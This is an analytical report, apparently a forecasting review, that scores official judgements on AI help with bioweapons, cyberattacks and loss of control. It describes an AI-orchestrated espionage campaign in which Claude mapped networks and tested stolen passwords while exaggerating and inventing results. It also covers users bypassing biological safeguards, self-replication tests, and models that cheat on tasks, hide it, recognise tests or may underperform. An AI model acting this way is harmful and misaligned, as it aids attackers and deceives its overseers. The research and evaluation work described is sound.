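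The trial came out 15 days after the second full international report. That report said that controlled studies and new benchmarks "suggest" AI can give "substantially more" help with weapons development than the internet alone, and that larger studies were needed to confirm this. It also mentioned an unfinished study funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that was one of the trial's two funders. So the international experts apparently knew that the most relevant evidence was coming, but their publication date was tied to a summit.

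Evidence on newer models is weaker because it comes from written plans, as in Anthropic's exercise with six biologists. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus. Each used either the new model Beam or the open model Kimi K3, without knowing which. The Beam group's top score was lower, and fewer of its plans scored above zero.

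The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial could not show this, because no participants worked without AI. It could only show which of the two models helped more, and the small sample and an outlier make even that uncertain. The plans that scored zero are weak evidence that a model's help was not enough for some novices.

There is also some evidence from real use. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that in September 2026 Anthropic reported working scientists getting round its biological safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm. This shows that determined users can get past the filters, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used AI to make a weapon.

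The trials also don't establish who benefits most. Hong and colleagues recruited people with almost no laboratory experience, whereas OpenAI was concerned that o1 could help experts. The 2026 review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. If so, a trial with novices could find little benefit even if the risk from trained people had grown.

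### Viruses designed by AI

The National Academies' judgement that no tool could design a virus from scratch was soon in doubt. By the end of November 2025, researchers had used a model trained on biological data to generate the complete genome of a working virus that infects bacteria, not people. The February 2026 international report called this the first case of generative AI designing a whole genome.

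This contradicts the judgement only if a variation on a known virus can count as "de novo". If it can, the judgement held for less than nine months, but on a stricter reading it still held in February 2026. The international report describes the result as a "significantly modified virus" generated "from scratch", which fits either reading. The committee was mainly worried about viruses that could cause an epidemic, and this experiment does not show that AI can design one.

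The committee had planned for such a change by recommending an "if-then" strategy, in which officials name a development in advance and decide what to do if it occurs. In one of its examples, a model that could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus" should prompt an assessment of the risk of weapons. The 2025 experiment came close enough to justify starting that assessment, so this part of the report may have remained useful for longer than its description of the technology.

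### Verdicts

| Judgement | Verdict | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| UK, October 2023: impact "still limited" | Held | 7 months, until the interim report |
| UK, October 2023: studies do not control for web search | Overtaken | Less than 7 months |
| International, May 2024: "no strong evidence" | Strict: held. Lenient: overtaken | 8 months, until the next edition; 4 months |
| Homeland Security, 2024: AI "may" help attackers | Cannot be scored | – |
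| International, January 2025: AI is lowering some barriers | Held | About 9 months, until the update |
| National Academies, March 2025: no tool can design a virus | Strict: held. Lenient: overtaken | At least 10 months; less than 9 months |
| International, October 2025: AI "could soon assist" | Cannot be scored | – |
| International, February 2026: developers "could not exclude" help to novices | Held | At least 10 months |

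The May 2024 judgement is the hardest to mark. OpenAI's test of o1 that September was evidence that a model could help experts plan, and the lenient standard accepts a developer's own test. But the interim report explained its judgement by comparing AI with the internet, whereas OpenAI compared o1's plans with those of experts, so the strict verdict seems fairer. Bengio and the other writers could have avoided this difficulty by naming the evidence that would change their minds, such as a trial in which AI doubled the success rate.

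The two judgements that cannot be scored might have done better if they had separated planning from production. The Department of Homeland Security was early on planning, since it delivered its report about five months before o1's results appeared. The First Key Update was late on planning, because Anthropic's trial had found that AI helped novices plan, and Bengio wrote five months later that it "could soon assist" users. Public evidence has not confirmed either judgement on production.

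The February 2026 remark that AI gives "substantially more" help than the internet also has to be judged separately for computer work and laboratory work. It was right about computer work, as the study of novices confirmed that month. It cannot be scored for laboratory work, because the trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to rule out a substantial benefit.

### Materials and hands-on skill

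The reports consistently treated practical difficulties as a limit on how much AI could help a weapons maker. In January 2025 the international experts wrote that "substantial expertise and resources remain necessary barriers", and the National Academies agreed that physical production was a barrier. By February 2026 the international experts were less sure and found it difficult to assess how much material barriers still held people back.

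The judgement about hands-on skill held for the models of mid-2025. Participants in the trial had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and unlimited attempts, but about 94% of them failed to complete the core steps. A real attempt would be harder because it would also involve buying materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one continuous process. But participants worked alone on a fixed schedule, and a patient group with one trained member might do much better.

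The trial did not test the supply of materials. One of the main controls on supply is screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check requests against known hazards. The January 2025 report cites a study in which some screening software missed many sequences that AI tools had redesigned to look unfamiliar, though updated software could catch about 97% of them. Screening can therefore work, but only if suppliers use it and keep it up to date. Public evidence is not enough to judge whether controls on supply would stop a real attempt.

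Automation could weaken both barriers. Some laboratories now let customers order experiments remotely, and the First Key Update reports that this can shorten certain experiments from months to hours. Robots could eventually replace some of the manual skill that the novices lacked. In 2024 the interim report noted that automated laboratories were too expensive for all but the most advanced malicious actors, although commercial services might partly change that.

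Some of the skills may also have been easier to learn than experts assumed. More than half of the people who had only the internet managed to grow cells. Experts had expected this to be difficult without a teacher, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

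## Checking the cyber judgements

Hacking doesn't require the kind of manual work that novices struggled with in the biology trial, so the official documents relied on a different limit. From 2023 to early 2026, British and international experts judged that AI could help with many parts of an attack but that a person still had to run it. They were right until the end of 2025. In April 2026 a model completed a simulated attack on a company network by itself, and several verdicts now depend on whether a simulation is good enough evidence.

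### "Fully automate computer hacking by 2025"

In Annex B, the UK Government forecast that AI was "unlikely" to do this. The forecast can be read in six ways, because the task could be narrow (carrying out one complete attack) or broad (doing nearly all of a hacker's work), and there are three possible deadlines for either.

Researchers came fairly close to disproving the narrow version early on. Bengio's interim report of May 2024 notes that models could already hack a highly insecure website without help. It describes a system in which a novice gives a model some security textbooks and a target site, and the model finds a working attack by trial and error. But the model returns the details to the novice, who would still have to use them to steal or damage something. If finding a way in counts as a complete attack, the narrow version was wrong on all three deadlines. That standard seems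 too low, because the hard part of automating an attack is joining the stages together.

The best evidence from real use is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published that November, attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

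Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

Even if humans did very little of the work, that would not settle whether the attack was fully automated. The operators might have approved each step only to stay in charge, in which case the model could perhaps have finished without them. However, Anthropic also found that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its work, so they were probably doing more than giving permission.

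Several security experts doubted that the attack was as autonomous as Anthropic claimed. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card calling the announcement a "marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that help other defenders recognise an attack. According to CyberScoop, he also said that hackers could already do what the report described with existing tools. Anthropic partly agreed with this point, reporting that the group relied overwhelmingly on openly available software and had mainly built a way for Claude to operate it.

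The 80–90% figure is therefore best treated as Anthropic's own estimate. It is based on the number and timing of requests, and outsiders don't have the records to check it. The dispute doesn't affect the verdict on Annex B, because people made the main decisions even by Anthropic's account, and they did more than that if the critics are right. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish in the real world.

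| Meaning of "fully automate" | End of 2024 | April 2025 | End of 2025 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model completes one attack by itself | Held | Held | Held | Mythos Preview did this in a simulation in April 2026 |
| AI can do nearly all of a skilled hacker's work | Held | Held | Held | Mythos Preview's tests left this open |

The forecast held in all six versions and scores 0.09. On the narrow meaning, however, the event came with the release of Mythos Preview, only 97 days after the latest deadline, so a 30% chance looks like a sensible estimate. Calling it a "remote chance" would have scored better, even though it would have been a worse judgement.

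### New malware

Annex B also predicted that up to 2025 criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in using AI to create novel malware. This prediction cannot be scored because "less likely" is not on the official yardstick.

The UK Government's evidence was mixed when it made this judgement. Annex B called experiments in evading detection "significantly less mature", but the government's discussion paper in the same package reported that AI had already helped create viruses that change over time to avoid detection.

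In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that underground markets were selling ransomware written by AI. Security researchers had also found experimental malware that contacts an AI service while running to generate new code. Such malware is easy to disrupt because the AI provider can suspend the attacker's account. Attackers could avoid this by hiding a model inside the malware, but models were still too large to hide that way.

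Criminals have been trying to use AI for cyberattacks. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to make malware and other attack tools, the most common kind of misuse. The figure doesn't show how much of the malware was new or whether it worked.

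Annex B was probably right if it meant that novel malware was less likely than AI-assisted scams. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI had very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes between 2024 and 2025, but that its contribution to the development of new attacks was probably secondary to other factors.

### The NCSC's first forecast

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber threats, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024. The report drew on classified intelligence. It used the official probability yardstick throughout, so its forecasts should be easy to score.

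The NCSC's main judgement was that AI would "almost certainly" (95–100%) increase the volume and impact of cyber-attacks over the next two years. After those two years, Bengio and colleagues found that AI was contributing to faster and larger attacks, but they were still uncertain whether it had increased the overall scale and severity. The NCSC had proposed treating a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks as a sign that attackers were using AI effectively. That is a poor test, because attacks can increase for many other reasons, and such a confident forecast should have come with a better one.

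Another forecast was that more advanced uses of AI in hacking were "unlikely to be realised before 2025". Unlike Annex B's deadline, this one has only one reading, the end of 2024. The public evidence from that year is mostly about social engineering, or tricking people into giving hackers access. The forecast therefore held as far as outsiders can tell, though a state that had used AI in an advanced attack would have had good reason to keep it secret. The forecast scores 0.09.

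The NCSC also estimated how much AI would help three kinds of attacker at five stages of an attack. It expected AI to help least with lateral movement, which means spreading from the first computer to the rest of the network. At this stage, it expected states and organised criminals to get "minimal uplift" and novices to get none.

This judgement looks too low for states. In the 2025 campaign, about 20 months into the two-year period, Claude mapped victims' internal networks, tested stolen passwords on one system after another and worked out what each password opened. If Anthropic's account is accurate, that was much more than minimal help.

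The NCSC had warned that its forecasts assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", which it defined as AI with a transformative impact on society, such as artificial general intelligence. This caveat does not excuse the error, because Claude Code in September 2025 did not meet that definition, and ordinary progress in coding agents was enough to make the forecast wrong.

### Sophisticated tasks and the DARPA contest

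Bengio's interim report of May 2024 found "no substantial evidence yet" that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks which could tip the balance in favour of attackers. The last clause makes this finding much harder to contradict, because the evidence would have to show both that AI can automate such tasks and that the automation favours attackers.

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, teams built systems that search real software for flaws and repair them without human help. In the semi-final in August 2024, three months after the interim report, the systems found 37% of the flaws that the organisers had planted. They automated a sophisticated task, but they were designed for defenders, so the judgement held for the eight months between the interim report and the next edition.

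The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge took place in August 2025. The international reports rely heavily on its results but describe them wrongly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* (2025) that one AI system had found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. These were the combined results of seven competing systems, as Axios reported at the time. The percentages also changed later, because a correction to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) put the number of planted flaws at 63, not 70. The teams found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43 (68%).

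The February 2026 report repeats the claim about a single system and adds that the system placed in the top 5% of over 400 mostly human teams. That can't be right either, because only 42 teams entered the DARPA contest and all the finalists were automated systems. The report seems to combine the contest with a different one.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final in *SoK*. The systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. To see how hard the flaws were, the researchers ran a conventional fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs until something breaks. It found 34 of the 63 flaws under laboratory conditions, without AI. The competitors found 22 that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to language models. AI therefore helped, but much less than the headline percentage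 suggests.

Reliability mattered as much as skill. The systems that came second and third stopped working partway through, and the winner built most of its lead after that. This fits the official reports' judgements about attacks, since a system may be very good at each task and still fail to keep going for six days.

Bengio's 2024 interim report identified what models lacked to carry out attacks on their own. It noted that they could not manage tasks with many steps, and that better planning could let them navigate complex networks and exploit flaws at scale. This statement gets no score because it only says what "could" happen, but it describes fairly accurately what Claude did in 2025 and Mythos Preview did in 2026, and it gave officials something specific to watch for.

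### Advanced attacks before 2027

The NCSC's second assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out on 7 May 2025. It judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would need to "remain in the loop".

The forecast resembles Annex B's but adds the word "advanced". "To 2027" could mean the end of 2026 or the end of 2027. The first reading is more natural, and under it the deadline was still a few weeks away in early December 2026.

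Mythos Preview is the main evidence against the forecast. Anthropic released it to selected organisations in April 2026, 11 months after the NCSC's assessment. Its takeover of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network was certainly end-to-end, but the attack is harder to call advanced because nobody was defending the network.

The forecast did not hold on the lenient standard, which accepts a simplified simulation, and scores 0.49. It can't yet be judged on the strict standard, but it will have held and will score 0.09 if nobody demonstrates an automated attack on a well-defended target before the deadline. The NCSC could have prevented the disagreement by defining an advanced attack.

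Part of the judgement about skilled people became outdated sooner. The NCSC expected that only highly capable states could use AI to its full potential in the near term, while novices would improve "from a low base". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop's summary, the report concludes that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. The cases include a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing exploits, the programs that take advantage of flaws.

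These cases are not a fair sample. In an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, Anthropic calls them the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. Its broader study of the 832 banned accounts supports a similar conclusion. Anthropic found that how well users organised the AI's work, and no longer their technical skill, separated the most dangerous from the rest. The NCSC was therefore probably right that people would still matter in 2026, but it expected them to matter for their knowledge of hacking.

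The same assessment contains one of the best forecasts in the British documents. The NCSC thought it "highly likely" that the most significant development would be AI that helps find flaws and turn them into working attacks. This happened with Mythos Preview. The forecast scores 0.02 if it still holds at the deadline. It is more impressive because in January 2024 the NCSC had expected AI to give even the most capable states little help with such work. The NCSC changed its mind in under 16 months, before most of the evidence was public.

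### How long the Key Update's judgement stood

The First Key Update (Bengio et al., 15 October 2025) said that AI still had "significant weaknesses" in carrying out full attack sequences without human guidance, and concluded that people working with AI were the main threat in the near term.

Anthropic had detected the Chinese campaign a month earlier but had not yet announced it. Its disclosure in November mostly supported Bengio and colleagues. The attackers were people working with AI, and the model invented results, a weakness of the kind the update described. But the update did not prepare readers for how little of the work people would be doing.

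The second full report, published 111 days later on 3 February 2026, repeated the judgement that AI systems were automating more parts of attacks but "cannot yet execute them autonomously". Bengio and colleagues attributed this to models running irrelevant commands, losing track of what they had done and failing to recover from simple errors. The models' skills were also uneven. One system finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

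The AI Security Institute published its Mythos Preview results in April, after the model's release on the 7th.

| Start of the count | To 7 April 2026 | To 30 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First Key Update, 15 October 2025 | 174 days | 197 days |
| Second full report, 3 February 2026 | 63 days | 86 days |

By the lenient standard, the Key Update's judgement remained correct for about six months, and the February version for two to three months. Three successes in ten attempts were enough to show that a model could complete the sequence without guidance.

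By the strict standard, both judgements still held in December 2026. A model that fails seven times out of ten, in a network nobody is defending, arguably still has "significant weaknesses". That October wording allows for occasional success. February's "cannot yet" does not, so the February judgement holds only if a simulated attack doesn't count as an attack.

Bengio and colleagues could hardly have known about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff began using three weeks after the February report came out. But they knew models were improving quickly, and a reader in May 2026 would have found nothing in the latest edition to suggest that models would soon overcome this limit.

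### Verdicts

| Judgement | Verdict | Score or duration |
|---|---|---|
| UK, October 2023: full automation of hacking unlikely by 2025 | Held | 0.09 |
| UK, October 2023: criminals "less likely" to create novel malware | Cannot be scored | – |
| UK, October 2023: defence "may lag behind offence" | Cannot be scored | – |
| NCSC, January 2024: AI almost certain to increase attacks | Cannot be scored | – |
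| NCSC, January 2024: advanced uses unlikely before 2025 | Held | 0.09 |
| NCSC, January 2024: minimal help to states with lateral movement | Strict: cannot be scored. Lenient: not borne out (too low) | – |
| International, May 2024: "no substantial evidence" | Held | 8 months, until the next edition |
| NCSC, May 2025: automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | Strict: cannot be scored yet. Lenient: not borne out (too low) | Lenient: 0.49 |
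| NCSC, May 2025: finding and exploiting flaws will be the main development | Cannot be scored yet, but likely to hold | 0.02 if it holds |
| International, October 2025: "significant weaknesses" | Strict: held. Lenient: overtaken | At least 13 months; about 6 months |
| International, February 2026: "cannot yet" attack autonomously | Strict: held. Lenient: overtaken | At least 10 months; 2 to 3 months |

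The strict verdict on lateral movement is "cannot be scored" because the NCSC never defined "minimal" and the only evidence is Anthropic's account of the campaign, which outsiders have not been able to check. Wherever the strict and lenient verdicts differ, the lenient one is that the experts expected too little of AI.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

The UK Government's discussion paper of October 2023 warned that defence "may lag behind offence in the short term". The word "may" makes this impossible to score, but the paper's reason is easier to check. It said that AI might need to become much more capable before it could help defenders find and repair flaws effectively.

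This described the first two years reasonably well. Criminals could immediately use the models of 2023 to write convincing phishing messages, whereas automated repair was still poor in the DARPA semi-final of August 2024. A year later the finalists took an average of 45 minutes to produce a patch and spent an average of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws the organisers had not planted. By then a shortage of capable AI was no longer the main obstacle.

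In 2026 defenders had the better tools first, but the resulting rush to patch has still put them under pressure. By early June, the organisations using Mythos Preview had each found about 200 serious flaws on average. For each flaw, someone has to confirm it, write a fix, check that the fix doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it.

People still had to do part of the work in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Two AI agents wrote patches for the 63 planted flaws, which cost about $341 in model fees. Some patches passed every automatic check but were still wrong, so human reviewers had to go through them by hand, which took two person-weeks.

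Installing fixes takes even longer. The NCSC reported in 2025 that the time between a flaw's announcement and its first use by attackers had shrunk to days, and judged that AI would "almost certainly" reduce this further. Attackers can also learn from a published fix where the flaw is. Every flaw that defenders find and repair therefore endangers anyone who is slow to update, and keeping up is harder when AI finds thousands of flaws at once.

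So defence can lag behind offence for a different reason from the one the UK Government gave. Bengio's interim report came closer in May 2024, when it noted that attackers could still succeed because installing patches across so many systems takes labour and time. Better AI does not remove that delay, and it may add to the backlog of patches by finding more flaws.

The NCSC saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and was almost certain that a divide would open between systems that kept up and a large number that did not. The first forecast was very safe, since hardly any technology reaches everyone in two years. But the restricted release of Mythos Preview is a good example of the divide, because a small business could not have used the model.

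Defenders' head start also depends on how soon open-weight models catch up. The NCSC said in 2025 that capable open models probably made it easier to build tools for both attack and defence. Barry estimates that open models are six to seven months behind on hacking, which would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. The gap could be longer than that for attacks with many steps, since open models did much worse on unfamiliar mathematics problems than their scores on public tests suggested.

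The gap also affects detection. Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign because the attackers were using its service, and it banned their accounts over the following ten days. It could have done neither if the attackers had been running an open-weight model themselves.

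## Checking the autonomy and loss-of-control judgements

Loss of control would mean AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. British and international experts have written since 2023 that AI lacks the capabilities for this, and the public evidence still supported them in December 2026. In the hacking campaigns that Anthropic detected, people gave the AI its goals. But the experts' descriptions of how much agents could do alone went out of date quickly, in one case the day after publication.

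### Agents and control, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023 the UK Government wrote that agents struggled with most tasks because they "often get stuck in loops". It said an AI system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and enough capability to succeed against countermeasures. The disposition could come from somebody's instructions or from goals the system's developers did not intend. The government saw early signs of such capability in manipulation and hacking, but said no system could replicate autonomously, which means copying itself onto other computers, staying there and adapting. It judged that, overall, these capabilities were "not sufficient to pose significant risks".

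According to Annex A, a catastrophe would require an AI system to outpace the measures against it, gain control over critical systems and keep people from switching it off. Many experts thought this highly unlikely. The annex also listed abilities that future models could have, such as telling whether they were being tested or in real use.

Bengio's interim report of May 2024 described a "broad consensus" that current general-purpose AI lacked the capabilities for loss of control, and the first full report repeated this in January 2025. The February 2026 edition made a similar finding but added that AI was improving in relevant areas, including autonomous operation. None of the reports specified how capable a system would have to be to overturn the finding.

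### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known evidence on autonomy comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its main measure, the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the agent's results go into a curve that gives its chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a person time *t*. One way to write the curve is:

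*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*, and *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80% chance of success, (*t*/*h*)ᵇ must equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4 to the power of 1/*b*. If *b* is 0.8, which is about right for Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon is between a sixth and a fifth of the 50% horizon.

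The figures in this table come from METR's data, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
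| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

The international reports gave time horizons at two different success rates. The First Key Update of October 2025 gave a horizon of over two hours at a 50% success rate, while the February 2026 report gave about 30 minutes at 80%. A reader who missed this difference could easily have concluded that agents had got worse.

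A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Which percentage is more useful depends on what the agent is doing. A software company can let an agent try several times and keep the attempt that works. An AI system trying to escape human control might be discovered after one failure, so the 80% horizon is more relevant to loss of control, and a horizon measured at a higher success rate would be more relevant still. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks.

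### Thirty minutes, doubling every seven months

Bengio and colleagues reported that the horizon doubled every seven months. If that rate had continued from 30 minutes in February 2026, the horizon after *m* months would be 30 × 2^(*m*/7) minutes.

| Date | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 37 minutes | 41 minutes |
| November 2026 | 77 minutes | 2.3 hours |
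| February 2027 | 98 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| February 2028 | 5.4 hours | 24 hours |

The faster rate in the last column comes from METR. On 29 January 2026, five days before the international report came out, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and cut its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. That was too late for the report to include, but even the old estimate was well under seven months. Seven months was closer to the average since 2019, which included several years of slower progress.

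Mythos Preview, released that April, had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. On the seven-month trend, no model would have reached this until about August 2027. METR's estimate is uncertain, but even the low end of its range, 1.6 hours, is about what the trend gives for February 2027.

The starting point was also out of date. METR added GPT-5.2 to its public results on 4 February, the day after the report appeared, and now estimates that model's 80% horizon at 66 minutes. A forecaster who started from GPT-5.2's release in December 2025 and used the 131-day doubling time would have expected a horizon of 3.1 hours in about June 2026, only two months too late.

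People who follow these measurements closely were also too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

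METR published its newest results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task has been doubling every 3.6 months. If this means 40 hours at a 50% success rate, METR's usual headline measure, it matches the top of Cotra's range. Dividing 40 hours by the ratios in the table of models gives an 80% horizon of very roughly 4 to 10 hours, compared with 77 minutes on the seven-month trend.

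### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a computer can check the answer. The people METR times are more like new employees than people who know the project, so a two-hour task might take an experienced colleague much less time. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically.

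The set also no longer had enough difficult tasks. METR warned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a range that includes its own 17.4-hour estimate for Mythos Preview. METR (2026) had found in March that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one statistical mistake had lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

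The trend is more reliable than any single time horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

The same multiple can also be harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a person needs to complete it. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The February report's projection covers almost exactly this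 harder range. That was a good reason to expect slower progress, but models improved faster.

For its November update, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". In one new task, models designed tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

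The sharpest criticism comes from Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares such horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, against an estimated 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam took the 26.7 hours from an extrapolation based on a general index of AI ability, not from a METR measurement. Even compared with the 3.1 hours METR measured for Mythos Preview, the horizons on real work are 15 to 20 times shorter.

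The 30-minute figure was therefore too low for the tasks it described, but it would be too high for everyday research at an AI company. A system trying to stay out of human control would face unfamiliar situations with no automatic marking, so the figures from real work may be the better guide to that risk.

### Copying itself to another computer

To replicate, an AI system would have to obtain money or computing power, copy its own trained parameters off the developer's machines, start the copy elsewhere and keep it running. The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, divided this into 20 groups of tasks. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored over 50% in 15 groups when it had ten attempts at each task, and in 9 groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud computers and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled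 to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

The institute concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, so the UK Government's 2023 judgement remained correct for at least 18 months. How much longer it remained correct is less certain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes rapid improvement in every area the institute tested, with performance in some areas doubling every eight months. An agent that can handle much longer tasks would probably also be better at keeping a copy of itself running.

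Open-weight models also make one step unnecessary, because an agent with internet access can download the parameters instead of stealing them.

### Recognising a test

Annex A was right that models could learn to tell a test from real use. Some experts had seen early signs of this in 2023, and models were doing it more often by early 2026. This ability weakens the evidence for every other judgement about what AI can't do, because a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly or behave unusually well.

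Developers don't know how often models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but it lists as one limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. The UK AI Security Institute found that every model it checked for cheating tried to exploit a task or its environment instead of solving the task as intended. Models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often left no sign of it in their written reasoning. Since models that hold back look less capable than they are, simply adjusting scores up or down cannot correct for both problems.

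Models are also getting harder to monitor while they work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

### AI's share of AI research

The UK Government wrote in 2023 that AI research was "mostly non-automated" and that more automation might speed up progress significantly, leaving less time to prepare for the risks. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

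Google DeepMind's figures are not directly comparable. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. A month later, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

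On these figures, people still led most AI research in the summer of 2026, even at Anthropic, so the 2023 description was still correct. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests it may not stay correct for long.

The share of research work that AI does is also different from how much AI speeds research up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Newsroom America reports that a METR study found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. For both figures to be right, AI would also have to make the work that people lead go about 1.5 times as fast.

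Outsiders can't properly check judgements about autonomy and loss of control. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR's published conclusions became less reassuring during 2026. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk was low for Anthropic's models as of mid-July, but METR thought those models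 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Whether the loss-of-control finding still holds

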